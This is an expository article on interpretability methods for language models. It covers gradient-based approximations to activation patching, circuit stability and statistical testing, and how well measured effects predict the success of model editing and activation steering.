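A gradient describes the output measure only near the point where it was calculated. Suppose the output is Y = min(M, 1), where M is the component's activation, so Y rises with M until M reaches 1 and then stays constant. M is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Moving M from 3 to 0 lowers Y from 1 to 0, so the true effect is 1.

| Method | Gradient used | Estimated effect |
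|---|---|---|
| Exact patching | None | 1 |
| Gradient at the clean activation (3) | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient at the corrupted activation (0) | 1 | 3 |
| Average of these two gradients | 1/2 | 1.5 |
| Average gradient along the whole path | 1/3 | 1 |

At M = 3 the output is flat, so the gradient there makes the component seem to have no effect. At M = 0 the output is rising, and the linear approximation extends that slope to M = 3. The average gradient along the path gives the correct effect because it accounts for the gradient being 1 on a third of the path and 0 on the rest.

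In this example, the output depends only on M, so noising and denoising have the same true effect and there is no interaction. The two gradient estimates still differ by 3, so a gap between gradient estimates for noising and denoising does not measure the interaction.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path from one input to another. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) apply it to connections. They mix the input embeddings of the two prompts in several proportions, run the model on each mixture, and average the gradients at the receiver's input. They then multiply this average by the change in the sender's output.

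They found five mixtures sufficient in practice, but using so few can give an inaccurate estimate. If M moves in a straight line from 0 to 3 in the example above, their formula uses the gradients at 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. The gradient is 1 at 0.6 and 0 at the other four points, so the estimate is 3 × 1/5 = 0.6 instead of 1. With 200 mixtures, the estimate is 0.99.

Integrated gradients also work with KL divergence from the clean output as the measure. This divergence is at its minimum in the clean run, so its gradient there is zero, and attribution patching for noising gives every component a score of zero. Integrated gradients avoid this problem because they use gradients on mixed inputs, which are generally not zero.

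Hanna and colleagues compared both kinds of gradient score with exact patching on six tasks in GPT-2 small. Scores from integrated gradients had a correlation above 0.8 with the exact scores on every task, and scores from a single gradient always had a lower correlation. But integrated gradients did not consistently have a smaller total error. Correlation can be higher without the error being smaller because correlation ignores scale. Estimates that are all double the true effects still correlate perfectly with them.

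The better correlation helped more on some tasks than on others. For subject-verb agreement, circuits chosen using a single gradient didn't work until they had about 1,000 connections, partly because this method underestimated the importance of the connection from the input embeddings to the first MLP layer. Integrated gradients avoided this. On the indirect object task, circuits chosen by either gradient method levelled off at about 60% of the model's logit difference, while those chosen by exact patching quickly passed 80%.

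Mixing whole prompts changes the bypass along with the component. In the earlier example Y = M × B, the component M and its bypass B both go from 0 to 1. Denoising M has an effect of 0, and noising it has an effect of 1. Along the mixed path, the gradient with respect to M is B, which averages 1/2, so integrated gradients give 0.5. This differs from both indirect effects, even with perfect numerical accuracy. Changing only the component's own activation along the path would keep the bypass fixed. Samuel Marks and colleagues average over intermediate activations instead of mixed inputs, but Hanna and colleagues point out that the computation this requires grows with the depth of the model.

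### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

Kramár and colleagues examined which important components a single gradient misses in Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. They found two common causes of these misses and proposed a correction for each.

One cause of error in gradient estimates is saturated attention. A head computes its attention weights from scores, and a weight close to 1 barely changes when its score changes slightly. Suppose a head divides its attention between two positions, and patching lowers the difference between their scores from 6 to 0. The weight on the preferred position falls by 0.498, from 0.998 to 0.5, but the gradient at the starting point predicts a drop of only 0.015. Kramár and colleagues therefore calculate the new attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the rest of the model. Doing this for all heads takes less computation than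 two ordinary runs.

The other cause is cancellation between a component's direct effect on the output and its effects through later layers. Suppose a neuron adds 5 to the output directly and later layers subtract 4.5, leaving a true effect of 0.5. If the gradient overstates the later layers' response by 10%, the estimate is 5 − 4.95 = 0.05, a tenth of the true effect. The erasure and self-repair described earlier make such cancellation common.

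To correct for it, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute values of the estimates. Suppose the model has 12 layers and one of them does all the erasing. Blocking that layer gives an estimate of 5, blocking the neuron's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other ten gives 0.05. The method divides the sum by 11, because one layer always contributes nothing to the direct effect, and gets 5.5 / 11 = 0.5. This matches the true effect exactly only because of the numbers in this example. The method is meant to keep the neuron from being overlooked, so that a researcher can then measure it by exact patching.

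Kramár and colleagues recommend this kind of verification in general, starting with the components that have the largest estimates. It reveals components whose effects the gradient overestimates, but misses those whose effects it underestimates, because those components are never tested. To look for these, Kramár and colleagues patch random subsets of the remaining components and compare the average effect of subsets that contain a given component with that of subsets that don't. This gives an upper confidence bound on the largest effect the search could have missed. The comparison is unbiased only if components do not interact, although in a simple model of interactions the bias is small when each subset contains few components.

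### Conductance and the order of components

Integrated gradients can put components in the wrong order even when they affect the output separately. Wu and colleagues trace this to the weights on the gradients. Let gₖ be the gradient at step k of a path with K steps, and Mₖ the activation at that step. The two scores are

integrated gradients = Σₖ gₖ (M_K − M₀) / K

conductance = Σₖ gₖ (Mₖ₊₁ − Mₖ)

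Integrated gradients assume that the activation changes by the same amount at every step. Conductance uses the amount by which it actually changes.

Suppose an input x moves from 0 to 1 and the output is the sum of two branches. Branch A has activation 3x² and adds min(3x², 1) to the output. Branch B has activation x and adds 1.5x.

| | Branch A | Branch B |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of patching the branch | 1 | 1.5 |
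| Integrated gradients, many steps | 1.73 | 1.5 |
| Conductance, many steps | 1 | 1.5 |

The activation in branch A changes slowly at first. It stays below 1 for 58% of the path, although only a third of its total change happens there. Integrated gradients therefore give the steep region too much weight and rank branch A first.

Wu and colleagues prove that this mistake cannot occur with conductance. They show that conductance satisfies additive order preservation, which means that when the output is a sum of separate branches, one branch has a larger absolute score than another exactly when patching it changes the output more. In such a sum, a branch's conductance adds up all the small changes in its contribution, so it equals the effect of patching the branch.

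Real components also take one another's outputs as input, and the guarantee does not cover this. In the example Y = M × B, conductance gives M a score of 0.5, as integrated gradients do. The scores of M and B add up to the total effect of 1, which is useful for dividing credit, but they don't give the result of either patching experiment.

### How effects vary between prompts

Méloux and colleagues computed the exact effect of every connection in GPT-2 small on individual prompt pairs from the indirect object and greater-than tasks, and compared these effects with gradient estimates. The standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean for the exact effects, but often larger than the mean for estimates from a single gradient.

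A connection's effect varies widely between prompts, but its average effect can still be estimated precisely, because the standard error of the average is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of independent prompts. With 100 such prompts, the standard error is 5% of the mean if the standard deviation is half the mean, and 10% if the standard deviation equals the mean.

Results can vary between studies for three reasons, and more data helps with each of them to a different degree:

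| Source of variation | Example | What more data does |
|---|---|---|
| Real differences between prompts | A head has an effect of 2 with one wording and 0 with another | Makes the average precise but leaves the differences |
| Approximation error | A gradient gives 0 when the true effect is 1 | Averages out random errors but not consistent ones |
| Selection by threshold | Two connections with similar scores swap places at the cut-off | Settles the order unless the averages are almost equal |

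In the flat-region example, if M is 3 on every clean prompt, the clean gradient gives an estimate of 0 for all of them, so even a million prompts would give the same wrong answer. Reducing such errors requires a better approximation or exact patching.

Selecting connections by their estimated effects can turn small errors into large differences between circuits. Suppose that two connections have average effects of 0.50 and 0.48, each with a standard deviation of 0.25 across prompts, and that only one of them fits in the circuit. With 100 prompts and independent errors, the weaker connection has the higher estimate 29% of the time. With 10,000 prompts, this almost never happens. The two circuits would count as different, although the two connections have nearly equal effects.

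### Circuits from resampled data

To see how much circuits depend on the sample, Méloux and colleagues used the bootstrap. They drew 100 new datasets from the original one with replacement, so that some prompts appeared several times and others not at all, and used integrated gradients to find a circuit for each. They did this for three models and the three usual tasks. The average Jaccard index between circuits was 0.561. Two circuits of equal size with this index share about 72% of their connections.

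The average covers very different cases. All the circuits were identical for subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, but the index was 0.33 for the greater-than task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct.

The index was 0.561 with the bootstrap but 0.790 when Méloux and colleagues generated new datasets. This gap is hard to explain by sampling alone, because the bootstrap is supposed to imitate drawing new data. The bootstrap circuits also matched the model less well. On the indirect object task in Llama-3.2-1B, their answers differed from the model's on 66% of prompts, compared with 15% with new datasets. The two sets of data probably differed in size or content, so 0.561 may overstate how much circuits change between samples.

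Wu and colleagues tested whether conductance makes circuits more stable. They drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and compared the resulting circuits in four GPT-2 and Pythia models. Circuits found with conductance overlapped across samples at least as much as those found with integrated gradients, and reproduced the models' behaviour about equally well. This suggests that some of the instability comes from the approximation rather than the model.

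### Circuits from different settings

Méloux and colleagues also kept the data fixed and changed the method. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, they tried seven combinations of gradient method, replacement activation and way of combining scores across prompts. On the indirect object task, the overlap between one of the resulting circuits and the most typical one was only 0.071.

These circuits had only nine and six connections, so an index of 0.071 means they shared one of their 14 distinct connections. Both also gave a different answer from the full model on 69% of prompts. The small overlap between them is good evidence that the search was unreliable in this case, but weak evidence about whether two circuits that work well would also differ. For subject-verb agreement, the seven circuits each had an index of 0.53 or more with the most typical one, although they too reproduced the model's answers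 poorly.

In GPT-2 small, most circuits for the greater-than task seem to share a few connections and differ in the rest. Across 330 circuits found with different settings, only 464 of the model's 32,491 connections appeared. Seven appeared in more than 80% of the circuits, while half of the 464 appeared in fewer than 10%.

In the noise experiment described earlier, the overlap between circuits varied most, relative to its average, at a noise amplitude of about 0.2. More data cannot remove the dependence on amplitude, because a different amplitude defines a different effect. Changing the replacement activation also defines a different effect, whereas changing the gradient method should ideally leave the result the same.

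Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting the overlap from at least 100 bootstrap samples, and tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. A fixed minimum is a rough guide, since losing a trivial connection lowers the overlap as much as losing a vital one. They acknowledge that weighting connections by importance might reveal a stable core.

### A confidence interval for the mean effect

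Suppose that a researcher noises a head on 100 prompt pairs and finds a mean effect of 0.50 on the logit difference, with a standard deviation of 0.25. The standard error is 0.25 / √100 = 0.025, and the 95% confidence interval is

0.50 ± 1.96 × 0.025, or 0.45 to 0.55

This interval assumes that the pairs are independent draws from the set of prompts the claim is about. If they come from ten templates, and the effect varies between templates but hardly within them, there are effectively only ten independent observations. The standard error is then about 0.25 / √10 = 0.079. With the larger multiplier for ten observations, 2.26, the interval is 0.32 to 0.68.

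Asiaee proposes intervals that do not require the scores to follow a normal distribution. They apply to any score between 0 and 1, such as a recovery limited to that range. The simplest has a half-width of

√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

where n is the number of independent tests and δ is the accepted chance of error. With n = 100 and δ = 0.05, the half-width is 0.136, so an average recovery of 0.60 has an interval of 0.46 to 0.74. A half-width of 0.05 would take 738 tests.

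Both kinds of interval assume that the researcher fixed the number of tests in advance. But people often run more prompts if the results are unclear and stop when they look convincing. If a component has no effect, a researcher who checks an ordinary 95% interval at five evenly spaced points during testing has about a 14% chance of finding at least one interval that excludes zero.

Asiaee therefore uses confidence sequences, which are intervals that remain valid however often the researcher checks them. A simple version divides the 5% chance of error among all possible stopping points. This makes the interval wider, with a half-width of 0.259 after 100 tests instead of 0.136.

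A more efficient version uses imaginary bets. For each possible value of the mean, a gambler bets on whether the next score will be above or below it. If that value is the true mean, the bets are fair, and the chance that the gambler's money ever grows twentyfold is at most 5%. The interval contains every value for which the gambler's money has not yet grown twentyfold, and it shrinks quickly if the scores vary little.

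Asiaee tested both versions on circuits of 3 to 13 heads for the indirect object task in GPT-2 small. The circuits' average recoveries were between 0.959 and 0.972. After 2,000 tests, the half-width was about 0.07 for the simple version and 0.005 for the betting version. The simple version needed 1,875 tests to establish that the 13-head circuit had an average recovery of at least 0.90, and the betting version needed 102.

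The method also lets a researcher focus on interventions that seem likely to fail. If the researcher samples an intervention three times as often as planned, each sample gets a third of the weight, so the average still estimates the result under the original plan. Focusing on likely failures helps to find them but can slow down confirming agreement. In one experiment on the digit classifier, it roughly doubled the number of tests needed to show that a simplified network agreed with the original at least 90% of the time.

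Asiaee states that these guarantees apply to a specified measure and distribution of inputs and interventions. They do not show that the measure captures the mechanism. The interval for a patch's recovery can still be very narrow when the patch succeeds by activating a hidden pathway. An interval for gradient estimates has a similar limit, because it describes the average estimate. In the example of the flat region, every estimate is 0, so the ordinary interval has zero width and excludes the true effect of 1.

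### Ranking hundreds of heads

An interval for one head's effect is misleading if the researcher chose that head because it had the largest measured effect. Suppose that 100 heads all have a true average effect of 0.10, and that each measurement has an independent standard error of 0.025. The highest of the 100 measurements will be about 2.5 standard errors too high on average, so the top head will appear to have an effect of about 0.16. If the researcher measures that head again on new prompts, the estimate should fall to about 0.10. Choosing heads on half of the prompts and measuring their effects on the other half avoids this bias.

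Testing many heads also produces false discoveries. If none of GPT-2 small's 144 heads had any effect, about seven of their 95% intervals would still exclude zero on average. The Bonferroni correction divides the accepted chance of error by the number of tests, giving 0.05 / 144 = 0.00035 per head. The multiplier for the standard error rises from 1.96 to 3.58, and the interval in the earlier example widens from 0.45–0.55 to 0.41–0.59. The multiplier grows slowly enough with the number of tests that correcting for all 32,491 connections is still practical, with a multiplier of about 4.8.

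Asiaee suggests this correction when a researcher scans many components. As alternatives, Asiaee mentions no longer testing components that are clearly worse than the best ones, or controlling the share of discoveries that are false instead of the chance of making any false discovery.

With enough prompts, nearly every component of a network will have a statistically significant effect, because few have an effect of exactly zero. A more useful test is whether the whole confidence interval lies above the smallest effect that matters for the task. Zhang and Nanda's threshold, two standard deviations from the mean effect of all heads, compares a head with the other heads. It does not show how much the head's average effect would change with new prompts.

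### Testing a whole circuit

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) developed statistical tests for entire circuits and applied three strict ones to six published circuits: two from compiled Tracr programs, and one each for induction, indirect objects, the greater-than task and Python documentation.

| Test | What a circuit has to satisfy | Circuits that passed |
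|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | It scores higher than the model about as often as it scores lower | Both Tracr circuits |
| Independence | After its removal, the remaining model's score is unrelated to the intact model's score | Both Tracr circuits, induction |
| Minimality | None of its connections matters as little as a random connection added to it | Both Tracr circuits, induction, documentation |

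The indirect object and greater-than circuits failed all three tests. The equivalence test is especially strict because it ignores the size of the differences between the circuit and the model. A circuit whose logit difference is 0.01 too low on every prompt fails, although it reproduces the model almost perfectly.

A circuit passes these tests when the data do not reveal a fault, so passing is easier with a small dataset. In the equivalence test, Shi and colleagues allowed the circuit to outscore the model on 40% to 60% of prompts. Suppose a circuit outscores the model on 70%. Chance could easily explain the excess if that is 14 of 20 prompts, since a true rate of 60% gives at least 14 a quarter of the time, but not if it is 140 of 200. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real fault.

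The minimality test assumes that a random path added to the circuit is unnecessary. Shi and colleagues applied the Bonferroni correction because they tested every connection. As a more direct check, they removed connections, starting with the least important. They could remove about half of the greater-than circuit and a fifth of the indirect object circuit without making either much less accurate.

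They also designed two more lenient tests, which compare a circuit with 100 random ones. In the sufficiency test, the circuit must reproduce the model's behaviour better than at least 90% of random circuits. It must beat at least 96 of the 100 to establish this at the 5% level. The researcher can make the test harder by using larger random circuits. The indirect object and greater-than circuits passed even against random circuits with 90% of the model's connections, so their performance is very unlikely to be luck.

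The other lenient test, partial necessity, checks whether removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random one. All four circuits from trained models passed when the random circuits were drawn from the rest of the model, but the documentation circuit failed when they could include any connection. For the indirect object and greater-than tasks, noising the circuit did more damage than noising the entire model, as Vaidvanathan and colleagues later found for the 26 heads. This did not happen when Shi and colleagues replaced activations with zero, so they advise against judging a circuit only by how much damage removing it causes.

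## Effect sizes as predictors of editing and steering results

Researchers often measure effects because they want to change the model later. Editing changes a model's weights, for example to replace an outdated fact. Steering adds a vector to the activations while the model runs, without changing the weights. A component with a large indirect effect on a behaviour seems a natural place to make either change.

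### Causal tracing and the best layer to edit

Kevin Meng and colleagues' causal tracing pointed to early and middle MLP layers, so their editing method, ROME, makes a small change to a weight matrix in one of those layers. ROME works well. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether tracing a particular fact predicts the best layer for editing it.

They used 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. For each fact, they restored five adjacent MLP layers at a time and recorded what share of the lost probability returned. They then used ROME to replace the true answer with a false one, editing one of nine layers at a time. If P is the probability of the new, false answer, the success of an edit is

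rewrite score = (P after the edit − P before) / (1 − P before)

At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between the tracing effect and the rewrite score was −0.13. Facts with larger tracing effects at that layer were, if anything, slightly harder to edit there. In most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. Hase and colleagues also calculated how much of the variance in rewrite scores each variable explained across all the layers:

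| Predictor | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Choice of layer | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

These figures partly reflect a ceiling effect, because ROME's average score was above 96% in every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But tracing hardly did better when Hase and colleagues scored the edits on paraphrased prompts, where there was more variation. The choice of layer explained 27.9% of the variance in those scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 30.3%. Tracing was no more useful for the 74 facts whose effects were concentrated in a few layers. Results were similar with GPT-2 XL, with a second dataset, and with a version of tracing that sets activations to zero.

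The best layer to edit also depends on what counts as a good edit. For example, changing an island's location might also make the model describe it as a university campus. Editing later layers generally caused less of this damage, although editing earlier layers worked better by most other measures.

Hase and colleagues then tried four other editing problems, each closer to causal tracing in some respect. They erased a fact, strengthened a fact, restored the answer the model gives when noise is added to the subject, and trained the model to give the true answer despite that noise. Across all the problems and four editing methods, the tracing effect explained at most a further 3.2% of the variance in rewrite scores. The largest gains came from the last problem, the only one that uses the same input as causal tracing. Even there, the choice of layer was a much better predictor.

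### Why an edit can succeed elsewhere

Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing and editing address different questions. Tracing restores an activation to test where the model carries a fact as it processes a prompt, whereas editing tests where changing the weights can alter the answer.

Suppose layer 5 adds 3 to the logit of "Paris" and layer 15 adds nothing relevant. Restoring layer 5 then has a large effect and restoring layer 15 has none. An engineer can still make the model answer "Rome" by changing layer 15 so that it adds 4 to the logit of "Rome". The original contribution remains in the residual stream, but the new one outweighs it. To erase the fact, the engineer could make layer 15 subtract 3 from the logit of "Paris".

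Hase and colleagues summarise their hypothesis as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They find this surprising, because later layers need the right information from earlier ones, and leave it for others to test. Makelov and colleagues later proposed a mechanism. They showed that ROME's type of edit is closely related to patching along a single direction, so it can work by activating a dormant direction in an MLP layer, whether or not that layer stores the fact.

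If edits can succeed in many places, a successful edit is weak evidence about where a model stores something. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) tested this with 16 attention heads that were thought to represent truthfulness. The best edits found at these heads worked about as well as retraining the full model, but the best edits found at 16 random heads often worked just as well. With a simpler editing method, the selected heads had looked much better than random ones.

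### Finding layers for steering

Steering, like patching, changes activations, so effect sizes might predict its results better. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) tested a related prediction on sign errors in mathematics, where a model writes one wrong plus or minus but does the rest of the calculation correctly. They converted the residual stream after each layer into token scores and measured each MLP layer's direct contribution to the sign. In all five models, most wrong signs got their strongest support in the last quarter of the layers.

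They then subtracted a "sign" direction from the residual stream, which flipped between 4% and 93% of errors, depending on the model and task. It flipped almost none in Phi-4, although 97% of its errors on determinants had peaked late, the highest share of the five models. About 15 of Phi-4's layers supported the sign, and the median lead of the chosen sign was 17.8 logits. A push of 5 logits would reverse a lead of 3 but not one of 17.8, so predicting whether an answer will flip requires knowing both the effect size and the lead.

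The intervention also changed signs whether or not they were wrong. In Llama-3.3-70B, it flipped 13 of 14 wrong minus signs in one task, but at the same strength it also broke correct answers that needed a minus sign. Agarwal and colleagues located the layers by their direct contributions, so indirect effects might still have predicted the differences between models better.

Patching was a good guide to steering in a study of models that generate music from text. In *TADA! Tuning Audio Diffusion Models through Activation Steering*, Staniszewski, Zaleska and colleagues (2026) patched the layers that read the text prompt. For example, they gave one layer the activations from a prompt asking for a violin while the others processed a prompt asking for a trumpet. They scored each layer using the recovery defined earlier, with the similarity between the music and the concept as the output measure.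 In one model, only two of the 24 layers scored above their threshold of 0.10.

Steering only the layers identified by patching gave a better balance between adding the concept and preserving the rest of the music than steering all layers. Restricting weight changes to the same layers made those changes less effective. The patching results, which came from changing activations, were useful for steering activations but not for choosing which weights to change.

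*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) found similar evidence in language models. The layers where patching best recovered the answer overlapped substantially with the best layers for steering. The agreement is coarse because both were ranges of layers, such as layers 12 to 18 in one Llama model.

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) matches the measurement more closely to the steering by using a steering vector to measure effects. The researchers added each layer's vector in turn and chose the five adjacent layers with the largest total effect. They call the measured effect the "normalised indirect effect", which is also abbreviated to NIE.

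### Heads chosen by effect and by consistency

A vector that steers well on one kind of prompt may fail on another. *Causality ≠ Invariance* compares two ways of choosing the heads that supply the vector. The study covered seven relations between words, such as antonyms and plurals, each in three formats: English examples, examples in another language, and multiple-choice questions.

One method ranks heads by their average indirect effect over all relations and formats. The sum of the top heads' outputs is called a "function vector". The other method ranks heads by how consistently they represent a relation. For each head, the researchers calculated how similar its outputs were for every pair of prompts, then correlated these similarities with whether the two prompts had the same relation. For example, a head scores highly if its outputs for antonym prompts resemble one another in every format.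 The sum of the outputs of this method's top heads is called a "concept vector".

In all four models tested, the top five heads by effect and the top five by consistency had no heads in common, and the top 20 had at most four in common. The two rankings are still somewhat related. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, the top 100 heads by each method had 28 in common, compared with about 10 expected by chance.

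The test prompts for both vectors gave three examples of one relation, then two English-to-French translations, and then a new word. Without steering, the models tended to translate the word. For "salty", Llama-3.1-70B gave the start of the French translation a probability of 49% and the antonym "sweet" 2%. The table shows which token's probability rose the most after steering towards antonyms, and by how many percentage points.

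| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English examples | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
| French examples | "su" (as in "sucré"), +31 | "sweet", +54 |
| Multiple choice | Opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

Across relations and models, function vectors steered more strongly when the format they came from matched the prompt's. Concept vectors had smaller effects but were more consistent across formats. Heads with a large average effect therefore steered well within a format, but their outputs also carried information about the format.

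Patching activations from one format into another didn't identify the concept heads either. The five heads with the largest effects still included some of the function-vector heads and none of the concept heads. The largest effect from multiple choice to English examples was 0.23, although the function vector from multiple choice mainly promoted a bracket. A difference in strength may partly explain this mismatch, since patching replaced one head's activation, while steering Llama-3.1-70B added the combined output of five heads, multiplied by ten.

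Concept vectors also had little effect on prompts without examples, so they seem to amplify a relation that the prompt already contains. The corrupted prompts paired unrelated words, which left no relation to amplify. If so, denoising would miss the concept heads, as it missed the heads that detect a repeated name in GPT-2 small. Noising the concept heads on clean prompts would test this explanation.

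### A circuit that failed on another prompt

Changing the wording can cause failures even within one format. In the earlier subject-verb agreement example, the circuit from the "senators" prompt made GPT-2 small favour the wrong verb form on the "parent" prompt. Wu and colleagues describe this as an intervention that acts against its purpose. They argue that nobody can reliably predict how steering a task's circuit will affect the model's behaviour on unfamiliar wordings.

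The wrong verb form alone does not show that the circuit pushed the output in the wrong direction. An empty circuit would reproduce the output for the corrupted prompt, "The teachers the parents", which calls for the opposite verb form. Wu and colleagues don't give the value of that output for this pair. The circuit's score of −0.224 would be a small step in the right direction if the value were −0.3, but a step in the wrong direction if it were −0.1. Either way, the circuit did not transfer to the new prompt. Wu and colleagues suggest using the overlap between circuits for different templates as a rough guide to how far to trust an intervention.

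### Designing measurements for a later intervention

Erramilli (2026), in *Mechanistic Tomography*, proposes choosing measurements to suit the intervention they will guide. The name comes from network tomography, which estimates traffic inside a computer network from measurements at its edges. Erramilli writes the problem as

y = Ax + w

Each row of A records how strongly one intervention changes each component. The vector x contains the components' unknown effects on the output, y contains the measured changes in output, and w is the difference between y and the linear prediction Ax. Estimating x from y is an inverse problem because the researcher infers causes from results.

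For example, suppose that changing component 1 alone raises the output by 2, and changing components 1 and 2 together raises it by 5. The estimated effects are then 2 and 3. If changing component 2 alone raises the output by only 1, no pair of separate effects fits all three results, which is evidence of a cross-interaction.

Part of w depends on the strength of the interventions. Strong interventions encounter more of the network's curvature. Weak ones magnify measurement errors, because the method divides each change in output by the strength. Erramilli therefore recommends testing the estimates at the strength the later intervention will use:

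1. Estimate the effects with the cheapest suitable method, such as gradients.
2. Use them to predict the results of new interventions at the intended strength.
3. If the predictions are all wrong by about the same factor, rescale them.
4. If large errors remain, add terms for pairs of components or choose different components.

One test used a small transformer trained on artificial sequences with a known hidden state. At the higher of two intervention strengths, gradient estimates explained 81.8% of the variance in the results of new interventions. Multiplying all the estimates by a single factor raised this to 96.0%. Eight trial interventions were enough to estimate the factor fairly well.

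In the same model, Erramilli used ten estimates of the hidden state to guide repeated interventions. Less accurate estimates left the model further from its target (a rank correlation of 0.95). A separate experiment mixed in a second, unrelated state. The error on the target fell from 25.0 to 4.8, but as an unwanted side effect, the unrelated state moved about twice as much as before.

On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, separate effects for three groups of heads explained 75.2% of the variance across new combinations of ablated heads. Adding an interaction between name movers and negative name movers raised this to 88.7%. In a related experiment, ablating the negative name movers raised the logit difference by 2.27 in the intact model but by only 0.44 with the name movers removed. Using the intact model's figure to predict the effect without the name movers would therefore overestimate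 it about fivefold.

Erramilli steered Qwen-2.5-7B along eight directions that separate harmful from harmless requests, and measured how likely it was to begin its response with a refusal. After calibration, a statistical model without terms for pairs of directions explained 98.3% of the variance on new combinations of directions and new prompts. Adding pair terms made no detectable difference.

This was a fairly easy test because the new strength, 0.75, was between the two used for fitting, 0.5 and 1.0. The prediction was also only for the probability of a few opening words, not for whether the finished response was a refusal. Only the experiment on the small transformer tested whether better estimates lead to better control.

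### Which predictions hold

Effect sizes have been most useful for predicting the results of interventions similar to those used to measure them. Patching has identified good layers for steering activations, and vectors built from heads with large average effects steer strongly on prompts in the format the vectors came from. Effects measured on combinations of components can predict the results of intervening on new combinations at similar strengths, if the prediction includes any large interactions.

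An engineer who wants to steer a model can use patching to narrow the search, then test the steering vector at its intended strength on new prompts in every format the model will encounter. The test should also measure behaviours that should not change. For editing facts, causal tracing is a poor way to choose a layer. Trying edits at several layers on a sample of facts works better, because the layer edited predicted ROME's success far better than the tracing effects did.
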